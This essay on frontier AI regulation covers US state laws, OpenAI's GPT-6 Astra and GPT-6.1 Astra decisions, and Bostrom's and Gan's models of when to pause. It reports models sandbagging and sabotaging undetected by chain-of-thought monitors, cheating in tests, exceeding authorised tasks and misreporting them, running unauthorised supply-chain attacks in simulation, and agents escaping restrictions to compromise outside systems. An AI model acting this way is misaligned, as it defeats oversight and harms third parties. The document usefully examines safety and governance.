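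If a regulator assigned a general-purpose model to a tier based on its most dangerous use, people couldn't use it to write emails until it had gone through medical trials. If the regulator went by its most common use, its answers to questions about chest pain would get no scrutiny. The developer can't test every use in advance because customers keep finding new ones.

### Two substitutes for tiers based on use

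One substitute is to sort models by their dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this with thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards, both during development and before release.

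Developers can test for these abilities without knowing who the customers will be. But the tests cover only a few dangers, and a model that can't hack computer systems may still give bad medical advice. Developers also set the threshold, run the tests and decide what counts as "many" systems.

The other substitute is to put the duty on whoever applies the model to a critical decision, as the EU's rules for high-risk AI will do in some cases. Suppose the hospital uses a general model to summarise nurses' notes for the doctor on call. The hospital can compare 500 summaries with the original notes and count how many leave out a falling oxygen level. The developer has no access to the notes and may not know the hospital uses the model this way. The hospital's results may not hold after the developer updates the model, so the hospital needs notice of each update or a right to keep the old version.

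Neither substitute protects the man with chest pain. The model can mislead him without having any dangerous ability, and he uses it directly, so no hospital tests its answers first. Only the developer can do that testing, and it could start with the medical questions people ask most often.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models, but most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe any part outsiders played in them.

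Other disclosures go only to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a model can cause harm before it is released.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires much the same information but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

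Neither law lets an official veto a release. SB 53 does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises not to release a model without certain safeguards would break the law if it released one without them. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of these developers, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. An official who wants to stop a release has to find another law and persuade a court. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from releasing new models until outsiders have verified their safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

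### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical hacking abilities. It slowed the model's development and expanded testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

The rating was based on several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating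 system from an ordinary user's account.

These results established that Astra was dangerous, but OpenAI released it because of other results, from tests of its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower, because OpenAI also has software that looks for misuse and can block it.

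OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. As with Utah's checked renewals, a clean record is more reassuring when there are more tests.

In OpenAI's staged release of Astra, most customers got a version without the most advanced hacking functions, which went to a small group of testers. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A drawback of the restriction is that a defender without access may not find a flaw before an attacker does. OpenAI also expects its safeguards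 to interrupt some legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity.

#### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI runs software that reads these steps and stops the model if it seems to be planning something unauthorised. Monitorability is how well such a check can detect misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this safeguard valuable but "fragile".

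OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitorability fell with Astra. The model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

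OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because these failures came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the software that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, there could be fewer flags partly because Astra's misbehaviour had become harder to detect. Testers could check this by counting unauthorised actions without using the chain of thought.

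Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same part of the network several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that some outside experts were more worried about later models, fearing that competitors will take the design further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that gave up some efficiency to keep its model's reasoning readable would be at a disadvantage.

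### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would persist in unauthorised ways.

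Withholding this model probably did less harm than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement between the two versions. OpenAI also plans to train the shelved model further for use in later models, so some of the benefit is only delayed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released in September 2026, with advanced hacking functions restricted | October 2026 release cancelled |
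| Evidence that decided it | Tests of hacking ability, refusals and respect for limits | Tests of respect for limits and honest reporting |
| Known weakness | Monitors could miss misbehaviour | More deception than in the previous version |
| Who could check the evidence | Anyone could read the published results, and a British government institute ran its own tests | No outside check reported |

#### What outsiders could check

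Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. In simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the victim will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's misuse filters switched off. Part of the difference may come from skill, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. The institute tested Astra before its release but published this result 25 days after the launch.

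GPT-6 Astra's testers could not have blocked its release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. It proposes that each company publish who can stop a release, how long they have had that power, whether anyone has used or tested it, and how many decisions have changed after a challenge. OpenAI has stopped a release, but its announcements about GPT-6 Astra do not name who approved the launch or anyone who could have overruled that person.

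A check before release would also come too late to prevent some harms. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions during internal training and testing and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI detected a problem much faster on 20 September, when another agent in training got round an internet block. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

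### Amodei's arguments and Anthropic's pledge

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not build extremely powerful AI while ignorant of how it works. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Amodei hoped it would lead to something like a brain scan, which could reveal a tendency to deceive even if the model behaved well in every test. He wanted such tools to detect most problems reliably by 2027 but feared that very powerful models would arrive first.

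Amodei had some evidence that interpretability research was useful. One team at Anthropic had given a model a hidden flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, and nobody yet knows how to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. A rule requiring such verification before release would therefore amount to a ban. Amodei did not propose such a rule. He thought nobody could stop AI's progress, and he wanted more research, light transparency laws and limits on chip exports to gain time.

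In September 2026 Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports his view that slower progress could allow a year or two for interpretability, testing and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. Evaluators with that access could examine internal tests like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, though access alone would not let them stop a release.

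Seven months earlier, Anthropic had itself weakened a promise to pause development. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

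One argument for this change is that a pause by one company may just let a less careful one take the lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is also when the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead amounted to a few months, so the condition for a pause may rarely be met. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown is consistent with the change, since a company loses less by slowing down if its competitors do too, but he thinks a strong global agreement is unlikely.

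### Bostrom's case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

He first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With a successful superintelligence, he assumes, everyone would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

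(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce the risk during a delay. The best waiting time in years is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

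where p is the risk of killing everyone if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces these results.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
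|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting often improves safety too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In Bostrom's more detailed models, developers move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers can then study the finished system.

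He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or secret military projects. He says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

#### People who are not yet alive

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this very uncharacteristic of him, because his earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A delay of a few decades would prevent only a tiny fraction of the future lives that extinction would prevent.

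If the aim is for humanity to survive, whoever its members are, the formula measures the harm from waiting by the yearly chance of extinction from other causes instead of the yearly death rate. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, and a successful launch would end it, a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of eight months. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but it would have to be many times higher to shorten the wait to a few months.

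Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* openly considers only people alive today and leaves the wider analysis for future work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant argued that such a restricted view should not guide decisions for a whole society. Another replied that governments usually consider an even narrower range of interests. Even if so, that does not justify ignoring future people when the decision could prevent them from existing. Even among people alive today, the old and sick would gain more from an early launch than healthy young people, who have more time to wait for a safer one.

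The argument also gives little support to releasing any particular product early. A delay of a few weeks to GPT-6 Astra leads to more deaths only if it postpones lifesaving treatments, and nobody has shown that it did.

### When safety research should come first

Gan, an economist, asks when researchers should do safety work. He models the months between AI that can automate all software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at almost everything. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, he assumes that this transition takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. In his model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late.

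Whether the company can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In the example, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months (18 plus the year's delay). If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

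One workable policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can do its planned capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. The company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so a hospital that relied on the company's model would have to manage without it. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version needs only 7.5 months of initial safety work, and customers lose about 4 per cent of the value of five years' service.

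Gan also calculates the best time for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works on the final model | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at once | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
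| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

An early pause is best or nearly best unless both stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting nine months lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. These results favour a late pause less than Bostrom's model does, mainly because Bostrom assumes a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system.

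The percentages should not be read as forecasts. The 75 per cent is one organisation's judgement, and Gan notes that the median estimates for comparable dangers in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule, and he leaves out how a competitor would respond.

Nobody has measured the most important quantity, which is how much more safety researchers achieve with newer models. Amodei thinks they achieve far more with today's models than they did a few years ago, but Gan points out that this does not give a regulator a figure to rely on. OpenAI's results do not provide one either. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempts to cheat in OpenAI's tests fell from 56 per cent to none, but the model's reasoning became harder to monitor.
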